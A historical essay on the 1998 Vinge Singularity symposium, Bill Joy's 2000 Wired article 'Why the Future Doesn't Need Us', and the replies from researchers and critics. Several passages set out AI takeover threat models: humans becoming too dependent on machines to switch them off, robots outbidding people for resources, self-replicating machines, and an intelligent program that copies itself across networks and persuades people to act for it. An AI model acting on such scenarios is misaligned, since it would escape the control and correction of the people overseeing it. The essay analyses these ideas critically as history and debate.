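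Hanson had also invited Minsky, Moravec and I. J. Good, but none of them contributed. Their absence means little, because 21 of the 34 people on the list wrote nothing, and a random choice of 13 contributors would have left out both Minsky and Moravec more than a third of the time. It is more significant that a list of people likely to be interested in the Singularity included so few academic AI researchers.

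Almost all of the contributors also accepted that machines could equal humans, a premise that many AI researchers would have questioned. The contributors argued about what would happen next.

### Would smarter minds speed up progress?

Hanson made the strongest case against runaway self-improvement. He asked readers to imagine an engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, then doing it again. If the task stays as hard each time, the improvements come faster and faster, as in the series of halving intervals. If each improvement is 1% harder to find than the last, they come at a steady pace, and if each is 2% harder, progress slows.

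Hanson thought the tasks would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years add less to a student's productivity. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen for decades without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers far more capable, but Moore's law had not sped up, because the chips had become harder to design. The chip example is the most relevant, since Vinge's forecast depended on machines that help design better machines.

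The weakness of these examples is that human minds, which did not get faster, still did much of the work in every case. Hanson's economic argument avoids this problem. He held that faster or cleverer thinking lowers the cost of some kinds of production, so economic output jumps once. It does not follow that the economy then grows faster every year.

Vinge replied briefly to this point, repeating the essay's argument about faster simulations and adding that the speed-up might look almost vertical to humans. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson accepted much of what Vinge had written about superhuman minds and focused on the speed of change. He pointed out that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years, although human brains had not become any faster. Over the last century, computers had become much faster without much change in the rate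 of progress.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that computers still did too small a share of the world's thinking to make a difference to economic growth, but that once they did most of it, their growth might determine how fast the economy grew. Hanson answered that even then, if computer power kept growing at its usual rate, the economy might double about every two years. He doubted that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

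Hanson doubted that a transformation would happen within weeks. But an economy that doubles every two years is 32 times as large after ten, so his objections should not have reassured anyone worried about the next few decades.

More argued that even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. He therefore expected a surge of progress spread over years or decades. Chislenko's objection was closer to what an AI researcher might have said. If researchers could model a small insect now, he wrote, a million times more memory and speed in forty years would only give them a lot of very fast insects. Going further would require better design methods, which hardware would not provide.

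### Unknowable minds and their goals

The contributors most often objected to Vinge's claim that the world after the Singularity would be unknowable. Hanson doubted that superhuman minds would be to us as we are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a good deal about possible kinds of minds.

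Bostrom also thought the claim was harmful, because if nobody can know anything about what follows the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. He thought people could influence the result, because they would build the first superhuman machines and could choose their values. A machine would not rebel just because it was intelligent. If someone had built it to want to turn the whole universe into park benches, it might be content to do that. Bostrom wrote that a machine could end up with values nobody intended, but only if its makers made a serious mistake.

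Yudkowsky told readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He thought it was dangerous to impose goals on an AI because the meaning of the words could drift, and a machine told to serve humans might come to count robots as humans. He proposed to build an AI without them and let it work out what was right. His plan depended on there being moral truths that a superhuman mind would discover and act on, and he admitted that if there were none, he could be "suicidally wrong".

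In 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both later became leading voices on the dangers of AI, identified a question that Vinge's essay had missed, which was how to give a machine the goals its makers intend. Their answers matter less than the disagreement between Bostrom and Minsky about how easily this could go wrong. Ordinary care may be enough if it would take a serious mistake, but if the slightest accident could do it, as Minsky feared, researchers would need methods far more reliable than those they used for other software. Nobody in the symposium tried to find out which view was right.

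Nielsen came closest to proposing work for computer scientists. He argued that the laws of physics and the theory of computation would limit even a superhuman machine, and gave as an example a problem that ordinary computers provably cannot solve efficiently. Researchers could learn more about such limits without knowing how to build the machine. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be known about superhuman minds, though a machine could stay within every limit he mentioned and still be very dangerous.

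### Vinge's reply

Vinge conceded a fair amount. He wrote that he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and that over the previous five to ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He still suspected that people could not understand superhuman minds, but said he had no decisive argument for this. He hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer. His worst case was an arms race between two countries that each believed the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good. Both might take enormous risks in the final hours, and he thought this could cause human extinction.

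Vinge also suggested a new way the Singularity might fail, which he half-jokingly called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's law. The best possible software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what the software could do, and a millionfold increase would add only about twenty times that amount. He did not claim this was true, but it was a more serious concession than the others because his forecast rested largely on hardware.

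He suggested watching how engineers designed large systems. If they kept using traditional deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to methods more like biology, he thought the Singularity was likely, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described as animals. Today's large neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, are fairly close to what he had in mind.

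In mid-September Vinge ranked the possibilities. His first was a very fast transition arising from many small computers spread through the world. His second was no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage such complex software. The next day Hanson gave up his attempt at a focused debate. He complained that Vinge's concept seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast those changes would come.

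This was a little harsh, since Hanson had told the list in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (1998) that Vinge had warned his teaching might make his replies slow or brief. But Hanson was right that the general idea of the Singularity meant something different to everyone, which was why he had asked about Vinge's version. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky replied that Vinge had only noticed the Singularity, and that he wanted to discuss the real event. An AI researcher who refuted one version of the Singularity in a journal could expect the same reply.

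The symposium did not reach academic AI in print either. It reappeared fifteen years later in *The Transhumanist Reader* as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

### Joanna Bryson's rebuttal

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson was already arguing that robots would not take over the world. In the 1990s she worked on Cog, a humanoid robot, at MIT's AI laboratory. In the middle of the decade she went to several talks that convinced her that some people really expected AI to replace humans. Some were excited by the prospect and others were afraid, but she thought they all wrongly assumed that whatever is most intelligent must win. She pointed out that calculators are better than people at arithmetic and have not taken over.

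In 1996 Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime wrote a paper called *Just Another Artifact*. They argued that people identify too closely with AI because they have too little direct experience of it. More experience would help them see that AI raises the same ethical issues as other things people build and rely on, such as works of art or sewage plants.

Bryson does not name the people she was answering, but describes them as researchers whose predictions had got into the news, some of them well-known scientists. This description fits Moravec better than Vinge, though she may not have meant him. Her paper is good evidence that predictions of a robot takeover were circulating among AI researchers by 1996 and that at least one researcher thought they needed an answer, but it does not show that she or her colleagues had read Vinge's essay.

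Bryson was right that intelligence alone does not make a machine want power. But a calculator cannot make plans or design a better calculator, so her comparison does not address Vinge's argument about machines that build their successors. It also does not address Minsky's fear that people would accidentally give a powerful machine the wrong goals. Bryson held that people are responsible for what their machines do, which gives them a good reason to prevent such accidents.

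The paper had little chance to influence the field. Part of it came out in 1998 at a cybernetics workshop that, as Bryson later admitted, had little academic credibility. Worries about harmful machines could appear at the field's main conferences, as they did in Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 paper applying Asimov's first law to software agents. But Bryson and Kime's argument reached IJCAI only in 2011, after they had rewritten it.

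## Joy's 2000 article in Wired and its public reception

Vinge's essay took five years to get a detailed public discussion. The *Washington Post* covered Joy's article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", on Sunday 12 March 2000, the day before that issue of *Wired* went on sale. The *New York Times* followed the next day.

Joy had given a short version of the argument the previous October, when the American Academy of Arts and Sciences admitted him. In the talk, later printed as Joy (2000), in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, he welcomed the prospect of curing diseases and making goods cheaply, then warned that small groups would be able to misuse the same technologies. He also mentioned the "doomsday argument", a disputed probabilistic argument that humanity may not have long left. He asked for a discussion about what people wanted to become, but did not ask anyone to give up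 research. He made that proposal in the article, which took him six months to write.

### Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after both had spoken at a conference. Kurzweil expected people to merge with robots. Joy had heard such ideas before and considered them science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and found him harder to dismiss. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

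One passage in the book describes what might happen if computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. If people let the machines make all the decisions, nobody can predict the result. Society might become so complex, and so dependent on the machines' decisions, that switching them off would amount to suicide, even if people never deliberately handed over power and the machines never seized it. If people keep control, a small elite will hold it and will no longer need anyone else's work. The elite might then kill the rest of humanity, or look after them like pets.

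Joy turned the page and found that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning".

Kaczynski's reasoning has some merit. It doesn't require machines to want freedom, unlike Vinge's image of a prisoner scheming to escape. But people can depend on something without losing control of it, as they depend on electricity grids and still decide how to run them. They would lose control only if nobody could judge the machines' decisions or find another way of making them. Kaczynski assumed that this would happen and didn't consider whether people could prevent it. A computer scientist might have treated it as a design problem and tried to build systems whose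 decisions people could still check.

Joy then turned to Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He expected people to delay this with laws that made the robot companies cooperate.

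Moravec's comparison with marsupials is weaker than it looks, because the marsupials, unlike people, did not design their competitors or write the rules of the competition. His economic argument is stronger, because machines could outbid people for land without hating them, and laws would protect people only while people could still enforce them. Moravec's and Kaczynski's arguments make up most of Joy's case about AI, and neither depends on machines that copy themselves.

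### Knowledge and self-replication

Joy's central claim was that all three GNR technologies (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics) would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb requires uranium or plutonium, large plants and specialised skills, so governments have been able to limit who builds one. Joy thought the new technologies would need none of these. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he feared "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" by individuals.

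The chance that someone will try to cause a catastrophe depends heavily on how many people have the means. Suppose that one in a million of those people would try in any given year. With a thousand such people, the chance of an attempt that year is about 0.1%. With a million, it is about 63%. Joy made the same point in an interview for Joel Garreau's report in the *Washington Post*, when he spoke of the risk of "one crazy person doing something very bad".

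Joy also worried about accidents. In Casey Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, published the same year, he said he was less concerned about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome nobody had foreseen.

Genetic engineering was the most advanced of the three technologies. Joy noted that American regulators had already approved about fifty engineered crops for unlimited release. He feared a "White Plague", named after Frank Herbert's novel, in which an engineered disease kills selectively. In nanotechnology he feared "gray goo", Drexler's name for tiny machines that copy themselves without limit and consume the living world. Joy thought the breakthrough needed to build such "assemblers" was quite likely within twenty years. He based his forecast for robots mainly on the millionfold gain in computer power he expected by 2030. He thought that once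 an intelligent robot existed, it would be a small step to a robot species that made improved copies of itself.

Roughly a quarter of the article deals with intelligent machines, including the meeting with Kurzweil and the passages from Kaczynski and Moravec. Nanotechnology takes up about a tenth, and engineered disease less than that. The rest covers all three together or discusses Joy's career, the history of the atomic bomb and ethics. But the machines come first, so a reader could easily think the whole article is about them. Markoff (2000) gave robotics only two sentences in his *New York Times* report.

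### Does self-replication mean loss of control?

Anything that copies itself can spread very fast. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine, floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, that takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion of them. But outside the bottle, the machines would have to find materials and energy and get rid of their waste heat. Joy accepted that a replicator would stop at "some sort of limit", but it could do great harm before reaching it.

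Whether people can stop a replicator depends on how many further copies each copy makes, on average, before something destroys it. The population grows if that average is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Defenders therefore need to prevent just over half of the copying if the average is two, and more than 90% if it is ten. This is often very hard, but it does not require the perfect defence that Joy told Walker would be necessary.

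Joy, however, pointed out that defenders would have to deal with every virus that anyone designed, including unknown ones, and a vaccine that controls one virus may do nothing against the next. If designing a new virus is quick and developing a vaccine takes a year, the attacker has a large advantage. His argument is strong for engineered disease, because natural epidemics already show that replication works in the open. It is more speculative for nanotechnology, because nobody had built an assembler.

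Joy's claim that the new technologies need no large facilities is weakest for robots, where it is wrong. Joy told Walker that a robot able to copy itself would be "almost like a wild species such as a rabbit". But rabbits live on grass, while a robot would need motors, batteries and computer chips, and in 2000 a modern chip factory cost more than a billion dollars. Robots could copy themselves without human permission only if they already controlled mines, factories and transport, and by then people would have lost control for some other reason.

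A program can copy itself in seconds onto computers that already exist. Of the kinds of replication Joy discussed, this is the most relevant to AI, but he treated it as the least dangerous. He wrote that replication in a computer network "can be a nuisance", whereas replication in the physical world could do substantial damage. That was a fair description of the computer viruses of 2000, but Joy overlooked the possibility of an intelligent program that could copy itself across a network, plan, and persuade people to act for it.

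### The atomic scientists and relinquishment

Joy compared his colleagues to the physicists who built the atomic bomb. The physicists started because they feared Germany would build one first, and most continued after Germany surrendered. Joy thought scientists had failed to learn from the arms race that followed. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, began in 1957, and he considered that roughly fifteen years too late. He wanted people to discuss genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) before anyone had built dangerous versions of these technologies.

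The comparison with the physicists works well as an argument about timing but is less helpful on what to do, because they worked in secret for one government, which could have ordered them to stop. Markoff reports that Joy expected the new technologies to be harder to control because companies were driving their development.

Joy wrote that the only realistic alternative he could see was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies he considered too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. To verify compliance, he proposed inspections modelled on arms control and strict codes of ethics for scientists and engineers. These codes would require them to report colleagues who broke the rules.

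Restricting AI research would first have required someone to decide what to prohibit, and Joy named no line of AI research that should stop. Most researchers were then working on narrow components, and nobody could say which of these, if any, led towards a robot species. If Joy was right that hardware would bring intelligent robots by 2030, the obvious thing to relinquish was faster chips, which would have meant restraining the whole computer industry, including Sun.

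The prohibition would also have had to cover every country with a capable industry, and inspectors would have needed access to private companies. The precedent of biological weapons is not encouraging. The United States gave up its weapons in 1969, and most of the world later signed a treaty against them, but the treaty had no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme in breach of it. Biological weapons also had no commercial customers. Joy told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in such advances in the commercial world, even though doing so was the only realistic alternative.

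Joy acknowledged that relinquishment would be difficult. In the article he wrote that people could work out what to relinquish if they agreed, as a species, on what they wanted, and that otherwise an arms race might be the greatest risk. This is close to Vinge's view that competition would defeat any ban, but Joy hoped people could still agree. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop the technology, Joy said that Sun had always struggled with being an ethical innovator. "We are tool builders," he added. "I'm trailing off here."

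Kurzweil argued that Joy's proposal was too broad. In a letter to *Wired*, reproduced in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), he wrote that giving up whole areas of technology would drive them underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists. He favoured "fine-grained relinquishment", which would rule out particular dangerous applications and allow time to develop defences. He took a similar position that October in *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), calling the developments inevitable and recommending ethical guidelines and oversight.

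Vinge also wrote to *Wired*. He liked Kurzweil's idea of choosing how narrowly to relinquish technology, and added that any kind of relinquishment was probably bad if enforcing it required people who had not relinquished the technology themselves. A ban on superhuman AI might have this problem, because if only a very capable AI could find secret projects, the police would need the technology they were forbidding to everyone else. His objection would not apply to a ban that inspectors could enforce by counting chip factories, but that ban would place a much heavier burden on everyone who wanted a computer.

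### In the newspapers

Both newspapers treated Joy's identity as a large part of the story. Garreau called the prediction striking because it came from a man who had invented much of the technology. Markoff observed that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy encouraged the attention, telling Garreau that he meant the article to recall Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible.

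The technologists whom Markoff quoted hardly discussed Joy's argument. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology and usually insisted that the next generation was different. This is a good reason to be sceptical of such warnings in general, but Myhrvold did not address Joy's reasons for thinking that this generation was different. Danny Hillis, the founder of Thinking Machines, said that few technologists tried to look at the whole picture and that most who did were optimists. Neither newspaper quoted a university AI researcher's opinion of the article.

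Coverage continued through the spring, when Salon (2000) described Joy as a crusader for slowing the technological race and reported that he had argued with Moravec and others at Stanford. In July Sid Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, wrote that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and mentioned forums at the Aspen Institute and an interview on CNN. By October, according to Princeton Info, Joy was publishing follow-ups and giving talks at least once a week. In November the media magazine *Brill's Content* put him on its list of influential people because of the article. Kilty (2000) noted this in *Bill Joy's Fears* before explaining why the article had disappointed him.

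The libertarian writer Virginia Postrel thought the argument had not earned this attention. In her review, *Joy, to the World*, subtitled "A techno-celebrity's childish manifesto", she attributed much of it to *Wired*'s talent for publicity. She was probably right that fame helped. Joy appeared in two national newspapers before most people could buy the magazine, which would not have happened to a less famous engineer with the same argument.

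The technology industry seems to have been much less interested. On 5 April the news site Wired News, which by then had a different owner from the magazine, ran a report by Lakshmi Chaudhry headlined "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'". Brown and Duguid (2000) published a rebuttal, as did Michael Dertouzos of MIT, whose piece the Foresight Institute excerpted in *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. But engineers in general could still have been indifferent even though a few senior people wrote essays.

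Joy agreed that the response had been weak. In April 2001 he said that the high-tech world had responded little because the article came out at the peak of share offerings. The Nasdaq did peak in the month the article appeared, and people about to become rich from new technology had a strong reason not to discuss giving it up. But share prices had been falling for a year by the time Joy said this. If the boom had been the main obstacle, interest should have grown after the crash. The explanation also fits company founders better than university researchers, most of whom had no shares to sell.

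### The letters to Wired

*Wired* printed about ten pages of replies from 85 readers in its July 2000 issue. The most useful description of them comes from a member of an email list where people had already criticised Joy severely. He expected *Wired*'s readers to do the same and was disappointed that most of the replies were favourable. Many people shared Joy's forebodings, or at least thanked the magazine for raising the subject. This account is more believable because its writer had no motive to exaggerate Joy's support. However, the editors chose the 85 replies from people who cared enough to write, so they are weak evidence of what readers in general thought.

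Even those who praised Joy often praised his willingness to speak rather than his proposal. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling approved of seeing an expert "step right up to the public podium like a responsible adult" and admit to a moral crisis. He added that one should always have the moral crisis first. The computer book publisher Tim O'Reilly wished that political leaders would be as moved by Joy's words as Edmund Burke had been by a farewell speech the painter Joshua Reynolds gave. In the passages quoted on the list, neither man said which research he would stop.

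One letter came from Jim Davies, then a graduate student in AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Letters to the Editor*, he described Joy's article as being about "the future of artificial intelligence", without mentioning plagues or gray goo. He objected to Joy's claim that computing power would make smart robots possible by 2030. He wrote that much of the most advanced AI research did not even tax the computers of the day, and that the bigger bottleneck was researchers' understanding of intelligence.

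Davies was describing his field accurately, and Chislenko had made much the same objection to Vinge with his example of very fast insects. But the fact that existing programs left a computer half idle did not mean that nobody could find a use for more power. Today's large neural networks depend on amounts of computing that no researcher had in 2000, and much of their improvement has come from using more of it. Joy was closer to the truth than Davies about the value of hardware, though he had no better idea of what software would use it.

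Davies's letter was short, and he did not discuss what should happen if people gained that understanding. A reader who accepted his point could still have asked how long that would take and whether anyone should prepare for it.

### Joy and his article since 2000

Joy soon began to put more weight on disease. At a forum in a cathedral basement in early 2001, according to a newspaper report reposted in *Re: Bill Joy again*, he told an audience of 200 that scientists might accidentally kill people, and that this was not science fiction. It had recently become known that Russian scientists had combined anthrax with a soil bacterium to produce a strain that resisted vaccines, and that Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice had accidentally created a disease that killed the mice. The Australian case was good evidence for the kind of accident he feared, because capable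 people with a harmless purpose had unexpectedly made something lethal, but he had no comparable evidence for robots.

By 2006 Joy's venture-capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation. He told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that scientists should stop publishing the gene sequences of dangerous pathogens. This was still relinquishment, but much more practical, because he could say exactly what he wanted people to withhold and from whom. He thought it would greatly reduce the risk with little harm to innovation.

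Joy also suggested requiring companies to buy insurance, with premiums that reflected the risk of catastrophe, so that the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell. This might make careless companies more careful, but it would not stop terrorists, who would not buy insurance. Insurers could also hardly price or pay for the extinction he had warned of in *Wired*. By then Joy did not expect extinction this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess". He talked to Huang about pathogens, cheaper computers and new materials, and did not bring up intelligent robots.

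Joy's public message had also softened. *Bill Joy At TED* describes an outcry after the *Wired* article, when people called him a Luddite, and a more even-handed later talk at the TED conference. He now advised people to proceed with caution, since they could steer the future even without being able to choose it.

In 2024 the economic commentator James Pethokoukis noticed Joy's article circulating again on social media, with help from Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, Pethokoukis wrote that nanomachines of the sort Joy imagined remained a science fiction cliché and that gene editing looked more promising than frightening. He also suspected that the article had helped to turn American nanotechnology research away from Drexler's ideas.

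Pethokoukis is right about Joy's timetable for nanotechnology. Joy thought assemblers were quite likely by 2020, and nobody has built one. No engineered disease has caused a catastrophe so far, which is reassuring but weak evidence, because Joy was worried about a rare event that would need to happen only once. Pethokoukis conceded most on AI, which he thought had recently become powerful enough for a serious debate about its effects, at least on jobs. AI has advanced further in the two years since he wrote, and Joy's warning about it, which many readers in 2000 found the most far-fetched part of the article, has held up best.

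Joy has not disowned his *Wired* article. CSGE, a group of Berkeley computer science entrepreneurs, invited people to hear him speak on computing from 1975 to 2025. Its invitation, *50 Years of Advancements*, lists the article with Berkeley Unix and Sun among the things he is known for. In his summary of the talk, Joy promised some thoughts on managing technology and, especially, on the future of scientific and AI computing.

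## Replies to Joy from heads of computer science laboratories and departments

Four heads of computer science laboratories or departments answered Joy in print between March and September 2000, and none of them supported relinquishment. Ed Lazowska chaired the computer science department at the University of Washington, John Seely Brown directed Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), Sid Karin directed the supercomputing partnership NPACI, and Michael Dertouzos directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Their replies appeared in a newspaper, a business magazine, a computing newsletter and MIT's own magazine, so their claims about intelligent machines did not need to pass expert review. Only Brown was known for AI research, for his work on tutoring programs and on programs that reason about how devices work.

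### Brakes on technology

Brown wrote his reply with Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley and advised PARC. Joy had described new technologies rushing towards society with nothing to slow them down. Brown and Duguid (2000) answered in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* that he could not see what could slow them down because he was looking only at the technology.

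Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at Caltech, predicted that uranium would heat every home and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would drive the family car. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century. By then it had about 100, and nobody was building more. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their reply written for the book *The Invisible Future*, Brown and Duguid (2001) blamed the shortfall on technical surprises, cost, protests, regulation and the interests of coal and gas producers.

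Brown and Duguid's example of nuclear power shows that a forecast can fail even when the physics behind it is sound. But reactors are unusually easy to stop, because each one needs a site where protesters can gather, a licence that regulators can refuse and a great deal of borrowed money. Joy's argument depended on his belief that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need no such plants, and the example doesn't account for that difference.

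Their second example, genetically modified crops, is a fairer test because seeds reproduce. Within about a year, protests and boycotts had turned a booming industry into a struggling one. The company Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and faced costs of hundreds of millions after it turned up in other people's grain. This taught companies to be careful, but by then StarLink, which regulators had approved only for animals, had already spread into human food. The backlash also didn't restrain the industry for long. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of modified crops in 2000 and about 190 million in 2019. Boycotts also work only against companies with something to sell, so they wouldn't stop a terrorist.

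In the longer chapter, Brown and Duguid also discussed self-replication, arguing that nothing replicates without the right surroundings and that people can change those surroundings, as they did when they learned to wash their hands. An artificial replicator would begin weak and depend on conditions its makers controlled. This argument is good for robots and nanomachines but much weaker for disease. Brown and Duguid wrote that a new virus must not be "too efficient", because it would kill its hosts and have nowhere left to spread. That helps to explain which viruses last a long time, but a virus designed as a weapon would not need to last. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still circulated for centuries.

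Brown and Duguid accepted that the new technologies might do a great deal of damage and doubted only that they would destroy society as a whole. This was a reasonable answer to Joy's talk of extinction, but it offered little reassurance to anyone who feared a smaller disaster, such as a plague that killed one person in ten.

### Skipped steps

Brown and Duguid say that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", assuming that once someone has taken the first step, the others will be easy. In 1945, before anyone had built a nuclear engine for a car, one enthusiast was discussing how to replace all 30 million cars on American roads.

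Joy did skip steps in his reasoning about a robot species. Brown and Duguid traced part of it to an article by Stuart Kauffman on self-copying peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Kauffman himself was unsure whether the discovery was "a mere curiosity or seminal". An engineer certainly cannot learn from self-copying peptides how to make a robot that can build another robot.

Forecasters who skip steps become overconfident. If a disaster requires ten more steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Someone who finds every step likely may greatly overestimate the chance of the whole sequence. But an 11% chance of catastrophe is very high, so this is a better argument against Joy's certainty than against his concern. The later steps may also become easier after the early ones, because an intelligent machine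 could help with the engineering, as Good and Vinge both expected.

Brown and Duguid observed that when explosive growth happens, forecasters have rarely predicted it. Their example was the spread of the World Wide Web after the release of Mosaic, an early browser. They meant this as a reason to distrust predictions, but it is also a reason not to feel safe just because experts don't predict explosive growth.

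### Robots and five-year-olds

Brown and Duguid's case against worrying about robots depended much more on the technology of the day. They wrote that robots' "inability to learn in any significant way" would leave them without common sense for a long time. In their view, computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They also thought that people learn to speak and think by living among other people, which robots did not do, and joked that artificial life would not threaten society until it could sing in a choir or survive a committee meeting. They expected software agents to complement people instead of competing with them, because agents were good at sorting data but poor at judgement.

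Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's AI laboratory and had no reason to play down its achievements, admitted in *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?* (2000) that humanoid robots could not tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board and had less dexterity than a one-year-old baby. But he also thought that machines with real wants and emotions must be possible in principle, and that the direction of progress was clear. Some programs without bodies could already learn. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program at IBM came close to the level of the best human backgammon players by playing against itself, though backgammon was all it learned.

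Raj Reddy also rejected Joy's forecast that year, and Brown and Duguid could soon cite a group of experts who did the same. At the Humanoids 2000 conference at MIT, participants collectively rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" at zero on a scale from zero to five. They had probably heard of Joy's article, since *Wired* editors attended and posters of the magazine's September cover hung in the AI laboratory, according to MIT News' *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future* (2000).

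The poll is useful evidence of what roboticists thought but poor evidence about the future, because "eventually" has no time limit and someone who builds walking robots has no special knowledge of what machines will do in two hundred years. In the opening talk at the same conference, Brooks said that people were "probably completely wrong" about how they would use robots in even twenty years.

### Gratitude and new institutions

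Despite all this, Brown and Duguid thought people should be grateful to Joy for warning of trouble ahead when so many other technologists said there was none. They called such warnings self-unfulfilling prophecies, because people who act on them can prevent the trouble, which makes the prophet look mistaken.

Brown and Duguid gave the economist Thomas Malthus as an example, which was a poor choice. Malthus's reasoning implied that by 2000 the population would be 256 times as large and food production only nine times as large. They reported that the population had grown sixfold. They credited better farming and smaller families in the cities, neither of which required anyone to heed Malthus. They also wrote that his exaggerated threat had helped justify the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

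Brown and Duguid's other precedents were better. Americans founded unions, professional bodies and charities in response to the upheavals of industrialisation, and governments created agencies to regulate atomic energy. Brown and Duguid wanted people to put as much energy into inventing institutions as they had put into technology. They ended the chapter hoping that society would prove Joy wrong by acting on his warning.

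This proposal was ambitious and closer to Joy's than they realised. They criticised him for relying on principled individuals to refuse dangerous work, but he had also called for inspections and professional codes. They did not say what kind of institution should deal with intelligent machines. They could point to the National Institutes of Health, which helped to monitor biotechnology laboratories, but on software agents they only asked who would be legally responsible when one caused harm.

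### Dertouzos on what nobody can foresee

Dertouzos objected to the idea that anyone could choose in advance which knowledge to give up. In his MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he called it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do.

Much of Dertouzos's evidence came from computing. In 1963 engineers built time-shared computers to divide the cost of a $2 million processor among many users. DARPA paid for the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, so that its contractors could share expensive machines. Both projects mattered mainly because they let people share information, though nobody had started them for that reason. He added that people could not even decide in hindsight whether cars had been good for society.

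These examples are a strong argument against giving up a whole field, because nobody can know what else would be lost with it. But he took almost all of them from inventions that turned out to be more useful than expected. Physicists, by contrast, foresaw the atomic bomb years before anyone built one. People can also restrict part of a technology without agreeing about the whole. They still disagree about cars, but many countries have required seat belts and banned leaded petrol.

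Dertouzos then argued that faster chips would not make machines smarter, just as moving your arms faster does not make you brighter. He wrote that computers were not intelligent in the normal sense of the word, and he saw no critical technologies "on the research horizon" that would make them so. He thought people should wait to see whether the danger was more than imagined, and stay "ready to stop" if it became imminent.

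The two halves of his argument conflict. If nobody can foresee where research will lead, a laboratory director's failure to see a route to intelligent machines is very weak evidence that none exists. Part of the route was already in print. Backpropagation, which engineers still use to train neural networks, had become widely known in 1986, and by 2000 banks were using networks trained this way to read cheques. Hardly anyone foresaw how much more such networks would do on faster chips.

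Dertouzos was also thinking of his profession's reputation. He wrote that blurring the line between what people imagine and what is likely was "tantamount to quackery". Computer scientists had good reason to insist on that line after the failed promises of the 1980s, but he never explained how likely a disaster would have to be before a respectable scientist could discuss it.

### Kurzweil's objection

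In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a debate in the same magazine, Kurzweil agreed with Dertouzos that Joy's remedy was wrong but disagreed with his reasons. Kurzweil pointed out that if every college biology laboratory can make a new disease, nobody has to foresee every use of the technology to see the danger. He added that a machine does not need human intelligence to be dangerous, and that self-replication requires little intelligence, as computer viruses had already shown.

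This answers Dertouzos's argument from unpredictability well. Kurzweil was less convincing when he made his own predictions. He said the rate of technological progress was doubling about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the current rate. The arithmetic works if one counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. Ten years at twice the current rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years. But Kurzweil gave no unit for comparing a year's progress in 2000 with a year's progress in 2090.

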